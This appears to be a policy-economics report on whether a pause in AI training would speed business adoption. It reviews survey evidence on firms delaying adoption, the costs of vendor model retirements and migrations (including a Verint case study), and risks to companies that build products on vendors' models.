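A halt would speed up adoption by firms that could already profit from today's AI but are waiting for something better. Forecasters can't derive the number of such firms from the theory of waiting, and it is hard to observe because, from outside, a waiting firm looks much like one that has no use for AI.

Waiting should be detectable, though. Firms that are waiting should say so when asked why they have not adopted, and those that keep postponing should fall behind their own plans. They should also buy less shortly before a new model comes out and more afterwards. Delay should be worst where integration is expensive.

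### How far adoption has got

The most detailed US figures come from a Census Bureau survey that samples about 1.2 million businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used its data and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The employment-weighted figure was higher, at 32%, because large firms use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17% to 20% up to early May. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and around 14% in retail. By July the national figure was 21.7%, according to a WeWork analysis reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

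Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 70% of firms use AI, based on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For Canada alone, *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) lists estimates from about 15% in official statistics to over 90% in a survey by the consulting firm KPMG. It attributes the range to differences in timing, questions, samples and definitions.

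The wording of a survey question can greatly affect measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any business function", and measured adoption nearly doubled, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* by the payment-card company Ramp. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for a surge in adoption.

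Canada's official survey allows a cleaner comparison over time, because its question has consistently covered AI used to produce goods or deliver services. Statistics Canada reports that 6.1% of businesses had used AI this way in the year to the second quarter of 2024, and 12.2% a year later. The figure reached 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Statistics Canada, 2026). Use tripled in those two years, while vendors kept releasing better models. Expected progress didn't stop firms from starting, but it may have slowed them. Nobody knows how fast use would have grown if the models had stopped improving.

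Most of this use is shallow. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) reports that about 70% of firms there use AI but only 7% use it significantly. More than half of the American adopters in the Census data use it in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and over 80% of their firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

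Firms also plan to spend little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives around the end of 2025. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. In a follow-up survey, smaller firms expected to put 65% of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and 24% into developing or customising their own systems. For larger firms, the shares were 54% and 31%.

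An office that subscribes to a chat assistant has little reason to wait, because the assistant takes almost no integration work and the vendor usually offers the next model through the same account. If expected progress is delaying anything, it is probably the move from light to deep use, and the headline adoption figures measure only whether a firm uses AI at all.

### The reasons firms give

In broad samples, most firms that don't use AI see no use for it. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that 63% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI say it isn't applicable to their operations. North Carolina's results are close to the national ones. Most of the Canadian non-adopters in Chawla and Arnburg's survey gave the same reason. The finance executives and the European firms answered differently.

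| Survey | Who answered | No use for it | Skills | Privacy or data concerns | Cost | Immature technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | 63% | 6% | 22% | 7% | Not given |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro-area firms using AI moderately, rarely or not at all | 16% | 25% | 19% | 9% | Not given |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US firms that did not invest in AI in 2025 | 21% | 36% | 36% | 18% | 42% |

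The 42% in the last row is the best evidence in any of these surveys that firms are waiting for better technology. It ranks above skills, privacy and cost. Uncertainty about what AI can do scored 33%. The sample leans towards firms large enough to have a finance executive (the median is 118 employees), and such firms can usually find some use for AI. In a wider Canadian survey two years ago, only 8.8% gave immature technology as a reason for not planning to use AI (Statistics Canada, 2024).

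But a halt would not necessarily speed up adoption by firms that call AI immature, since they may mean that today's models make too many mistakes to be worth using at all. The stability claim depends on firms that think today's model would be profitable but would rather wait for the next one. The Canadian questionnaire doesn't offer that as an answer, and no such answer appears in the other published results.

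The finance executives' answers still give a rough ceiling on the share of firms that put off starting. About 41% of firms in the survey had not invested in AI in 2025, and 42% of those called AI immature. If all the firms that called it immature were waiting for a better model, they would make up 17% of all firms. However, 85% of firms expected to invest in 2026. If 42% of the remaining 15% still called AI immature, only about 6% of firms would be waiting by the end of that year. Today's models would not be good enough for some of those firms, and a halt would keep them from adopting AI. The ceiling doesn't include firms that have a few subscriptions and are putting off something more ambitious.

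Interviews can reveal more about firms' motives. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 105 medium and large firms. Many described their use of AI as experimental. They were unsure how large its effects would be and when they would come, partly because of the pace of technological change. They were also unsure what to use it for, what resources they would need and how governments would regulate it. These answers don't show that firms had postponed profitable projects to wait for the next model.

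Some of the other obstacles have little to do with model quality. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told firms how much their domestic competitors had invested in AI. Firms had underestimated the share of competitors investing by about 18 percentage points on average. Those that received the information raised the share of investment they planned to devote to AI by nearly two percentage points, a noticeable change when the average firm planned to devote 9%. They did so because of what they learned about their rivals, while the models on sale and the firms' expectations of them stayed the same.

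Distrust is harder to classify. In the Australian Government's *AI adoption insights*, around 65% of small and medium-sized businesses that were not adopting AI cited distrust of its decisions or a strong wish to keep people in control. Some of them might adopt it after watching a fixed model perform well for two years. Others might want a more reliable model, which they would not get during a halt, or might never let AI make the decisions.

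### Plans and what came of them

One test that depends less on the list of reasons is to survey firms about their plans and later about what they did. If firms kept postponing because a better model was always a few months away, actual use should repeatedly fall short of what they had planned.

In the third quarter of 2023, US businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed. Adoption has since caught up with expectations. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption was in line with this by the end of June. In late 2025, a little over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026.

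These totals could hide some postponement if firms that adopted AI without planning to offset others that dropped their plans. A firm that had decided to wait two years would also report no plan, so it would not be counted as missing one. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 22.2% of US businesses did not know whether they would be using AI in six months, and some waiting firms may be among them. Still, the results seem inconsistent with a large group of firms that repeatedly plan to start and then put it off. Many delays also look short in Europe, where Il Sole 24 Ore reports that almost half of the euro-area firms that were not using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026.

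### Investment after ChatGPT

Another approach is to look at firms' spending instead of their survey answers. Priyank Gandhi and colleagues did this in a 2026 study of the period around ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They used a measure of workforce exposure, meaning how much of a firm's work consists of tasks that generative AI could do. According to Tewari's summary, firms with greater exposure reduced investment after the launch. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the technology and to the option to wait.

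Tewari's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it cannot be used to estimate how many projects are being delayed. The finding also does not by itself establish the stability claim, because it concerns investment, which is not the same as AI adoption. If a law firm puts off leasing another floor because AI may change how many junior lawyers it needs, it is waiting in the theory's sense, but it may be buying AI licences in the same month. A halt might lead it to sign the lease sooner without changing its use of AI.

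Higher borrowing costs could be part of the explanation. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* that exposed firms' credit spreads widened after ChatGPT's release. A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe borrower such as the government. Spreads rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, or about $80,000 a year on $100 million of debt. That seems too little to explain a large fall in investment by itself, and the firms' share prices rose, which should have made it easier to raise money by selling shares. But the wider spreads suggest that lenders saw new risks in these firms, and managers may have seen them too.

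The timing is another problem, because interest rates were rising quickly in late 2022 and many technology companies were cutting back after expanding during the pandemic. Exposed firms, meaning those whose work generative AI could do, are common in software, finance and professional services. A comparison of exposed firms with others could therefore reflect the end of the pandemic boom unless it fully separates AI exposure from industry. Even if the result does reflect waiting, it shows how firms reacted when the technology was new. By 2026 they had had almost four years to learn what language models could do, and their reasons for holding back may have changed.

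### What happens around a new release

If waiting is common, purchases should dip before a new model that buyers know is coming and recover once it arrives. A rise after the release is not enough to show waiting, because it could also come from buyers who would never have bought the old model. Only the dip beforehand distinguishes the two groups, which matters because a halt would bring forward only the purchases of buyers who had been waiting.

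*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) examines company spending after the autumn 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's programming agent. The paper measures a company's exposure to AI by its "AI beta". In finance, a beta usually describes how strongly a share price moves with a wider index. Companies with higher AI betas increased capital spending more over the next three quarters, by roughly 10% for each unit of beta. The link with research spending was much weaker and was not statistically significant in some versions of the test.

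This points in the opposite direction from the ChatGPT result, and it counts against the idea that a striking new release makes exposed firms wait for the next one. However, a company's share price can move with AI because the company sells AI or the chips, buildings and electricity that AI needs. If such companies drive the result, it reflects a construction boom among suppliers and is little evidence about adopters. The comparison also starts at the release, so it cannot show whether firms were holding back beforehand.

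The Census survey publishes results every two weeks, but it is too imprecise to show a brief dip in adoption before a major release. About 117,000 businesses, roughly one in ten of those asked, answered while its AI supplement was running, according to Bonney and colleagues. If they split evenly across the survey's six panels, about 19,500 answered in each round. With that many answers, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by up to 0.8 percentage points between rounds, while use rose by only about 0.3 points a round between January and July 2026. Even if every business in the country had stopped adopting AI for two weeks before a major release, the survey would probably not have shown it. The pause would have to last at least five weeks to be detectable. Competing vendors also release models so often that it would be hard to find a period without releases for comparison.

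ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported a dip in the Census Bureau's AI adoption figures in 2025. It gave no evidence that the firms were waiting for a particular release, and failed projects or ordinary survey noise could also explain the dip. The article also noted that the bureau's survey question was narrow at the time.

Payment records are more promising because they show when a firm began to pay and for what. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses them to track small firms' spending on AI services. It counts a business as an "adopter" if it has ever paid for such a service and as a "user" if it pays during the period being measured. Only the number of users, or of new adopters each week, could show a dip, because the total number of adopters can never fall. The records miss free tools and AI built into other software. They would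 be most useful for studying releases whose dates buyers knew in advance, especially those a vendor then postponed.

### Buyers who waited for other technologies

Without such a study, older cases give some idea of how large the effect can be. The best-known is Osborne Computer, which sold one of the first successful portable computers. In 1983 the company revealed that a better machine was coming. In the usual telling, dealers cancelled their orders for the old one, and the company ran out of cash and was bankrupt by September. People in the industry still call a drop in sales after a premature announcement the "Osborne effect".

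But Osborne also had serious problems with production and management, its rival Kaypro was already selling a portable with a much larger screen for less money, and buyers were moving to IBM-compatible machines. Some customers who seemed to be waiting for the next Osborne may have bought a Kaypro instead. Similarly, when an AI vendor's sales fall before a launch, customers who seem to be waiting may be switching to a competitor's model that is already on sale.

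Apple's iPhone sales in one quarter of 2017 are a smaller and better-measured example. Apple sold about 51 million iPhones, around 1% fewer than a year earlier, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, blamed a pause in purchases on frequent reports about future phones. The true effect could be larger than 1%, because sales might have grown without the reports. Cook also had a motive to describe lost sales as postponed ones. But even if he was right, the great majority of buyers did not wait.

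The 56K modem is a case of buyers waiting for a standard. In 1997 two groups of manufacturers began selling modems that nearly doubled the speed of a dial-up connection, but their designs were incompatible. A household got the higher speed only if its internet provider had chosen the same design. In a 2006 study, the economists Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman found that providers tended to choose a different design from their local competitors, which kept the market split. The International Telecommunication Union settled on a common standard in February 1998, and adoption then became much easier.

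A training halt would do only part of what the common modem standard did. It would freeze the ranking of existing models, so a firm would not have to worry that the vendor it chose in March would be behind by September. But it would not make one vendor's model interchangeable with another's. Modem makers also sold to unsure buyers by promising that they could upgrade many early modems to the eventual standard through software. In the terms used for AI, this raised upgrade capture, so buyers had less reason to wait even before the standard was settled.

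Phones and portable computers are poor guides to AI subscriptions. Someone who bought an Osborne computer the week before its successor came out was stuck with the old model, whereas a subscriber to an AI assistant usually gets the new model for the same fee. The comparison works better for a custom AI system that a firm would have to rebuild to use a new model.

### Organisational change as the limit

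Both the stability claim and the funding claim assume that adoption responds strongly to what happens to the models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, a halt would speed up or slow adoption only a little. Firms that need three years to retrain staff and redesign their work would need about that long whether or not a better model came out.

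The surveys give this view considerable support. In the euro area, a shortage of skills is the most common barrier in both high-adoption and low-adoption countries. Firms complain more often about incompatibility with existing systems where AI is already widespread, as one would expect if the way they are organised becomes an obstacle after the first trials. In the Census data, most businesses that use AI have made no operational changes to support it. Kristina McElheran, an economist who studies how firms adopt technology, told MIT Sloan that if one part of a system changes, the rest has to change at the same pace or "things start to come unglued".

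Young firms can buy the same models as older firms but have fewer old systems and habits to change. Euro-area firms founded around or after late 2022 are more likely than older ones to use AI intensively. In JPMorganChase's payment records, small businesses founded in 2025 reached 10% adoption within six months, while an older group took more than six years. The second comparison overstates the advantage of being young, because much less AI was available during several of those years. But if expected progress in AI were the main reason firms delay adoption, young firms should be delaying too.

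The strongest objection to this view is that organisational delay may be a form of waiting for better models. A manager who expects an agent to take over a whole process next year has little reason to redesign the process this year around a model that can do only half of it. In a survey, the manager's firm would appear short of skills or burdened with old software, although it could have paid to fix both.

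A firm's choice of preparations should help distinguish waiting for better models from other causes of delay. Cleaning up data and training staff remain useful whichever model comes next, but detailed instructions and checks written for one model may not. A firm that does the first kind of work but puts off the second is probably waiting for better models. A firm that does neither has a problem that a halt would not solve. The Australian firms had invested heavily in cloud computing and data infrastructure, which some of them needed before they could use AI well, but their use of AI remained mostly experimental. This is equally consistent with waiting for better models and with slow, orderly preparation.

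The evidence suggests that waiting for new models has a small effect on whether firms start using AI, but it doesn't establish how much waiting affects how deeply they use it. None of these surveys supports an estimate that a halt would quickly bring in a large share of today's non-users.

### Mistakes that inflate the estimate

Counting every business that doesn't use AI as one that is delaying adoption overestimates the delay. In the summer of 2026, roughly four in five US businesses reported that they did not use AI or did not know whether they did, but most of those with no plans to use it see no application for it. A small restaurant with nothing to automate will not adopt AI because training of new models has stopped.

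Pilots are also hard to interpret, because a firm may run one just to find out whether a tool works or whether its staff will use it. Some surveys don't count pilots separately. Chawla and Arnburg's questionnaire groups experiments and pilot projects with "very infrequent use", and 29% of firms chose that category. A pilot is evidence of delay only if it succeeded and the firm could afford to expand its use of the tool, but waited because of what it expected from the next model.

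Surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it need particular care. A consulting firm gains if executives believe that nearly all their competitors have adopted AI. A vendor gains if they believe that waiting is the main obstacle to adoption, since it can offer a discount or promise free upgrades. The samples also tend to contain customers and other people already interested in AI. Such surveys can suggest questions, but a forecaster should not take a rate of delay from them without seeing who responded and which answers they could choose from.

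The share of firms that are waiting can be a misleading measure of delayed adoption, even when the survey is sound. If 6% of firms were waiting and most of them had ten employees, a halt would add little to the work done with AI. A few large banks that had postponed rebuilding their claims or lending systems could matter more, and they would appear in all these surveys as firms that already use AI.

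## Counting what model turnover costs adopters

Firms that build on an AI model have to migrate whenever the vendor retires it, and the stability claim holds that a training halt would spare them this work. The value to them depends on how often they migrate, what each migration costs and whether the new model does the job better than the old one. Surveys about why other firms hold back from AI can't measure what adopters spend to keep their systems running.

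### From notice to switch-over

Suppose the insurer's claims system runs on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that on 23 November 2026 the company told developers it would retire this model on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Requests to Opus 4.5 will fail after the retirement date, so the insurer has 60 days, including the Christmas holidays, to move its system to another model.

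The insurer first has to find every system that uses the model. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their usage, broken down by model and by the key each program uses to identify itself. The record won't cover models inside software that it buys from other companies. For example, Make, a workflow-automation company, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail unless they chose another model.

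Next the insurer chooses a replacement. The model the vendor recommends may cost more, respond more slowly or run only in countries where the insurer is not allowed to send its data.

Engineers then adapt the code and the instructions, because a new model may reject requests that the old one accepted. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, lists several such changes for customers moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For instance, developers could no longer write the opening of the model's reply or set the parameters that control how much its answers vary.

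OpenAI advises customers to retest by sending representative requests to both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. The insurer would rerun past claims and have people review those where the two models disagree. The *Gemini migration guide* on Google's developer forum also recommends a load test, which the insurer may need to check that the new model can handle its busiest hours. If the results are good enough, the risk and compliance managers would approve the change.

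The switch itself can be quick. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a customer with reserved capacity can have Azure move its traffic to the new model in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, or it can run the two models side by side and move the traffic manually. Afterwards someone has to watch for errors that the tests missed.

Vendors differ in how they treat customers who miss a model's retirement date. Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests for the retired model. Google's developer service has been sending requests for several retired models to a newer one and charging the newer model's price, and Microsoft automatically upgrades most ordinary Azure deployments unless the customer has turned this off. Automatic upgrades prevent an outage, but a firm can end up making decisions with a model it has not tested.

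### How long models last

Google sells its Gemini models through a developer service, which is simpler to sign up for, and through Google Cloud, which is aimed at larger organisations. The two services have different rules. The table shows what each vendor promised or did in 2026. Microsoft's figures come from its mid-2026 schedule.

| Vendor | Notice before retirement | Examples of time from release to retirement |
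|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised versions and image models, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months; GPT-4.1: 21 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14 months |
| Google, developer service | About 15 weeks for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 4 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17 months; Gemini 4 Argon: 9 weeks |
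| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 months |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days ahead | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1: 18 months; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5: 12 months |

Model lifetimes have been getting shorter. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, available for 25 months, but most of the models it released in 2025 have lasted 12 to 14 months. Notice periods have shortened too. In June 2025, Anthropic gave six months' notice before retiring Claude 3 Opus, but it has given about two months' notice for every model whose retirement it has scheduled since December 2025.

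Customers cannot always rely on a vendor's stated policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. It said it had not deprecated the models and would serve them "until further notice", then gave that notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later.

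The same model can also have different retirement dates on different services. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on its commercial cloud in October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date, but will keep it on its US government cloud until October 2027. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks on Google's developer service, yet Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it as supported in mid-November, more than a month after the developer service dropped it. A forecaster should therefore use the dates of the service a firm buys from.

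These lifetimes start when the vendor releases a model, so the time a customer spends integrating it shortens the time it can be used. If the insurer takes nine months to integrate a model that lasts 12, it gets at most three months of use before its first migration. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a post on Google's forum, a developer asked what to do about an application built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team was about to launch it after a break in the project and had just learned that the model had two months left. Turnover is hardest on firms that integrate slowly, which are often the firms with the most at stake.

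### One company's migration

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a model migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for call-centre staff who need an answer while a customer is on the line. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. Verint sells more than a dozen products that use language models and has had to replace the models roughly every 12 months.

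The company wanted a replacement at least as good as Haiku, but having people grade every candidate's answers would have taken too long. It used automatic checkers instead, including AI models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. To test how reliable the checkers were, the company had three people grade 146 answers and compared their verdicts with the checkers'.

The checkers made many mistakes. On Verint's own test questions, the correctness score from RAGAS, a widely used testing toolkit, passed about 76% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The company's best checker, which compared each answer with the full source text, passed about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. A careless model could have scored almost as well as a careful one. One of the human graders also made a mistake, misreading a rule about pensioners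 and marking a wrong answer correct.

The Bayesian method corrects for the checker's mistakes and keeps track of how uncertain the correction is. Let *t* be the share of correct answers that the checker passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. On Verint's questions, the best checker passed 37 of the 40 answers that people had marked correct and 5 of the 14 they had marked wrong. If every value of *t* and *f* was equally likely beforehand, these counts give each a range of plausible values, described by a beta distribution:

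*t* ~ Beta(38, 4) and *f* ~ Beta(6, 10).

The averages are 0.905 and 0.375. The range for *f* is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.58, because people had found only 14 wrong answers. A computer draws one value of each at random and turns every verdict into a probability. Treating each answer as equally likely to be right or wrong before the check, the probability that it is correct is

*t* / (*t* + *f*) if the checker passes it, and (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t* − *f*) if not.

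At the average values, an answer that passes has a 71% chance of being correct, and one that fails has a 13% chance. The computer averages these probabilities over all the test questions for the old model and for the new one, takes the difference between the two averages, and repeats the process with new draws. The spread of the results gives a 90% interval for the difference. Verint dropped a candidate if this interval included zero or favoured Haiku.

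This method probably understates how much the models differ, because it starts by giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct, however well the model did on the other questions. If a new model answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly, and the checker made mistakes at its average rates, the model's pass rate would rise by only about 5 points, and the method would report a gain of about 3. Casey and colleagues also assume that the checker errs equally often with every model. Their results are therefore better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how much more accurate it is.

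Eleven models had passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Two of them could not reliably produce the output format the product needed, three were not clearly better than Haiku, and one was too slow. Of the remaining five, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's recommended replacement, was the most accurate. But it cost more than the old model and was available in only one of the four non-US regions where Verint compared the finalists. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model in a lower price tier that it could run in all four regions, and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files.

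Casey and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-32B was about 10 percentage points more accurate than Haiku on the company's own questions and 6 points more accurate on a public test. It also declined to answer 3% of the company's questions instead of 12%, and responded in about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.1. Verint had considered its old system good enough and migrated because it had to, and ended up with a better and cheaper one. Casey and colleagues don't put a price on the migration, but a fair estimate of its cost would have to subtract these gains.

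The team rewrote the instructions for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, but no new version was clearly better on both tests. Amazon's tool appears to have lowered accuracy on the public test by about 3 points. The original instructions, written for Haiku, worked well on several other models. If this is typical, testing accounts for more of a migration's cost than rewriting does. The company will need less human grading next time, because it can reuse the graded answers to check new models on the same questions.

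### Changes in behaviour and the need for approval

A new model can be more accurate and still cause problems for the software around it. On the public test, Nova Pro's typical answer was 18 words long, while Haiku's was 108, with the same instructions. A person reading the answers would adjust easily, but a program that expects several sentences might not. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. This was partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code, which are harmless to a reader but prevent a program from running the answer as is.

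Regulated firms that replace a model may have to prove again that their system is fit for use. In 2011 guidance, US regulators asked banks to validate the models they rely on and to revalidate them after material changes. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a medical-device maker's plan for software changes in advance, but a plan for regular updates might not cover replacing the whole model. If approval takes four months and a firm gets 60 days' notice that its model will be retired, it has to start the process before the notice arrives or go without the system for about two months.

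Data rules can prevent a customer from using a replacement model. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another post on Google's forum, came from the developer of a family wellness application that must process its data in Canada. Google had notified the developer that the model's status would change in October 2026, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, the European Union or worldwide. Google Cloud added a Canadian version of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 9 November, and the developer could not have engineered a solution before then.

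### A worked example

A firm that has estimated its own costs can easily calculate how turnover affects a project's return. Suppose a system costs $300,000 to build and benefits the firm by $200,000 a year for three years. If the model stays the same, the firm gains $300,000 in total. If the vendor replaces the model every year, the firm has to migrate twice, and at $60,000 per migration its gain falls to $180,000.

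This assumes that the new models are no more useful to the firm than the old ones. If each instead raises the yearly benefit by a fraction *g*, the improvement pays for the two migrations when

3*g* + *g*² = 2*M* / *B*,

where *M* is the cost of a migration and *B* is the benefit in the first year. The right-hand side is 0.6 here, so *g* is about 0.19. Turnover is a net cost to this firm only if each new model raises the yearly benefit by less than about 19%. The cost of building the system doesn't affect the result. If a regulated firm paid $120,000 for each migration, the threshold would be about 36%, and for a firm that could migrate for $30,000 it would be about 10%.

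The 19% refers to the benefit to the firm, which can grow much more slowly than a model's test scores. If a system already handles 90% of claims correctly, even a perfect model could handle only 11% more, unless the firm gives it new work. A programming agent that completes a third of its tasks has far more room to improve. Turnover is therefore most likely to be a net cost for simple, settled uses that today's models do well, such as sorting documents.

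The firm would gain the most if it could keep the old model and migrate only when it wanted to. The table compares each firm's total gain over three years, in thousands of dollars, across the three cases.

| Rise in yearly benefit with each new model | Vendor forces a migration every year | Halt, with no migrations | New models arrive, but the firm can keep the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 300 | 300 |
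| 10% | 242 | 300 | 300 |
| 19% | 301 | 300 | 323 |
| 30% | 378 | 300 | 378 |

At 19%, a firm that can choose whether to upgrade skips a model and migrates once, at the start of the third year. This firm is never better off under a halt than with long support for old models, because a halt removes the option to upgrade as well as the obligation. The comparison excludes price changes.

### Whether a halt would keep models in service

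The stability claim also assumes that vendors would stop withdrawing models if they stopped training new ones. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", which supports this assumption, since a halt would leave few or no new releases to make room for and more computing power to spare. But OpenAI said in an email, which a customer posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, that it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model, and it could still want both during a halt.

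The effect of a halt would also depend on each vendor's retirement policy. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, so under that rule its newest models would stay in service as long as nothing replaced them. Microsoft sets a date at launch and says that it grants no extensions. It plans to retire GPT-5.5 from Azure in April 2027, and a halt that began tomorrow would not change that date unless Microsoft changed its policy. Microsoft probably would change it if it had no better model to offer, since customers would otherwise leave. Vendors do sometimes postpone retirements. In September, Google Cloud delayed the retirement of one image model by more than five months.

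A firm that has built on an older model could still lose it during a halt, though the newest models would probably stay available. Anthropic lists 16 active models and could cut them to four or five unless the halt required long support. Many customers would then have to migrate once, early in the halt, and would have stability afterwards. For the firm in the example, one migration would reduce the gain under a halt from $300,000 to $240,000. If vendors could still release models they had already trained, they would have a further reason to retire old ones.

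A ban on training wouldn't stop vendors from changing the safeguards and tools around a model that stays in service. Anthropic adjusted safeguards before it brought back Fable 5. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder and its service for testing models to shut down on 30 November 2026, so firms that relied on them had to adapt even if their model hadn't changed.

A model that is never retrained also becomes out of date, because its training data includes nothing about later laws, products or software. This hardly affects a system like Verint's, which answers only from documents that the company supplies and can update. It affects a programming assistant more, because the assistant may keep suggesting code for old versions of other people's software, although web search would help. If ageing knowledge cut the benefit in the example by 10% a year, the firm's gain under a halt would be $242,000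 instead of $300,000. With one forced migration as well, the gain would be $182,000, almost exactly what it would be with yearly turnover if up-to-date knowledge were the new models' only benefit.

### Getting stability without a halt

Some firms can already keep a model longer. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that lets a customer keep using a model after its public shutdown date. Azure's commercial cloud supports versions of GPT-4.1 that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) for a year longer than the original. Its government cloud also supports the original for that extra year, but typically offers the old and new versions of a model together for only 30 days. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but has not given a date.

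The strongest guarantee of keeping a model is still to run an open-weight one on machines the firm controls. Renting the same model from a cloud company is less dependable because the company can stop offering it. Microsoft scheduled several versions of Meta's Llama and of DeepSeek's models for removal from Azure in the summer of 2026, even though anyone could still download them. To get the full benefit, a firm has to pay for the hardware and for people to run and secure it. That may be worthwhile for a bank with dozens of systems, but rarely for an office with one.

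These options limit how much stability a halt could add. Firms that value a fixed model very highly can often have one now, and many firms have chosen a hosted model they know the vendor will retire. Some of them would rather have the improvements. Others may find that nobody sells long support for the model they need at a price they can afford. A halt would help this second group most, but a law or contract guaranteeing three years of support would also help them and leave them free to upgrade.

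Migration may also become cheaper. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a feature that moves a customer's project to the recommended replacement, and similar agents could find the affected systems, update the code and run the tests. In the Verint study, though, automatic tools for rewriting instructions achieved little, and most of the automatic checkers were poor. But the study tested only small samples in English, and both the tools and the checkers depend on models that are improving. If agents cut the cost of each migration in the example to $10,000, a halt would save the firm only $20,000 over three years, and new models would offset that if they raised the yearly benefit by just over 3%. A firm that must have people validate and approve every change would save less from automation, so it would still have more to gain from a model that stayed the same.

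## Judging whether companies would build more products on fixed models

Many firms adopt AI by buying products from companies that build on someone else's model, so what they can adopt depends partly on which products look worth building. Product companies have to pay for migrations too, but the bigger risk for them is that the model vendor's next model may do the product's job unaided, or that the vendor may start selling a competing product.

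### Companies that vendors overtook

Harvey sells AI software to law firms. In 2024 it published a test of legal work on which its own system, built with OpenAI, beat the general models available at the time. In May 2025 it reported that seven general models outscored that system. Harvey survived by offering customers a choice of the newer models, but much of its work to make the original system good at law had lost its value in less than a year.

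Yichao Ji, a co-founder of the AI agent company Manus, described in July 2025 how GPT-3 had made the language models he trained at an earlier start-up irrelevant almost overnight. He wanted Manus to benefit from each new model instead of being made obsolete by it.

Other companies have lost ground to a vendor's product. Cursor makes a programming tool and buys access to Anthropic's models. In 2025 Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code, which went on to earn more than either Cursor or Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. In 2026 Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then added so many features just before the release that it competed with their own products. Figma pulled out, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

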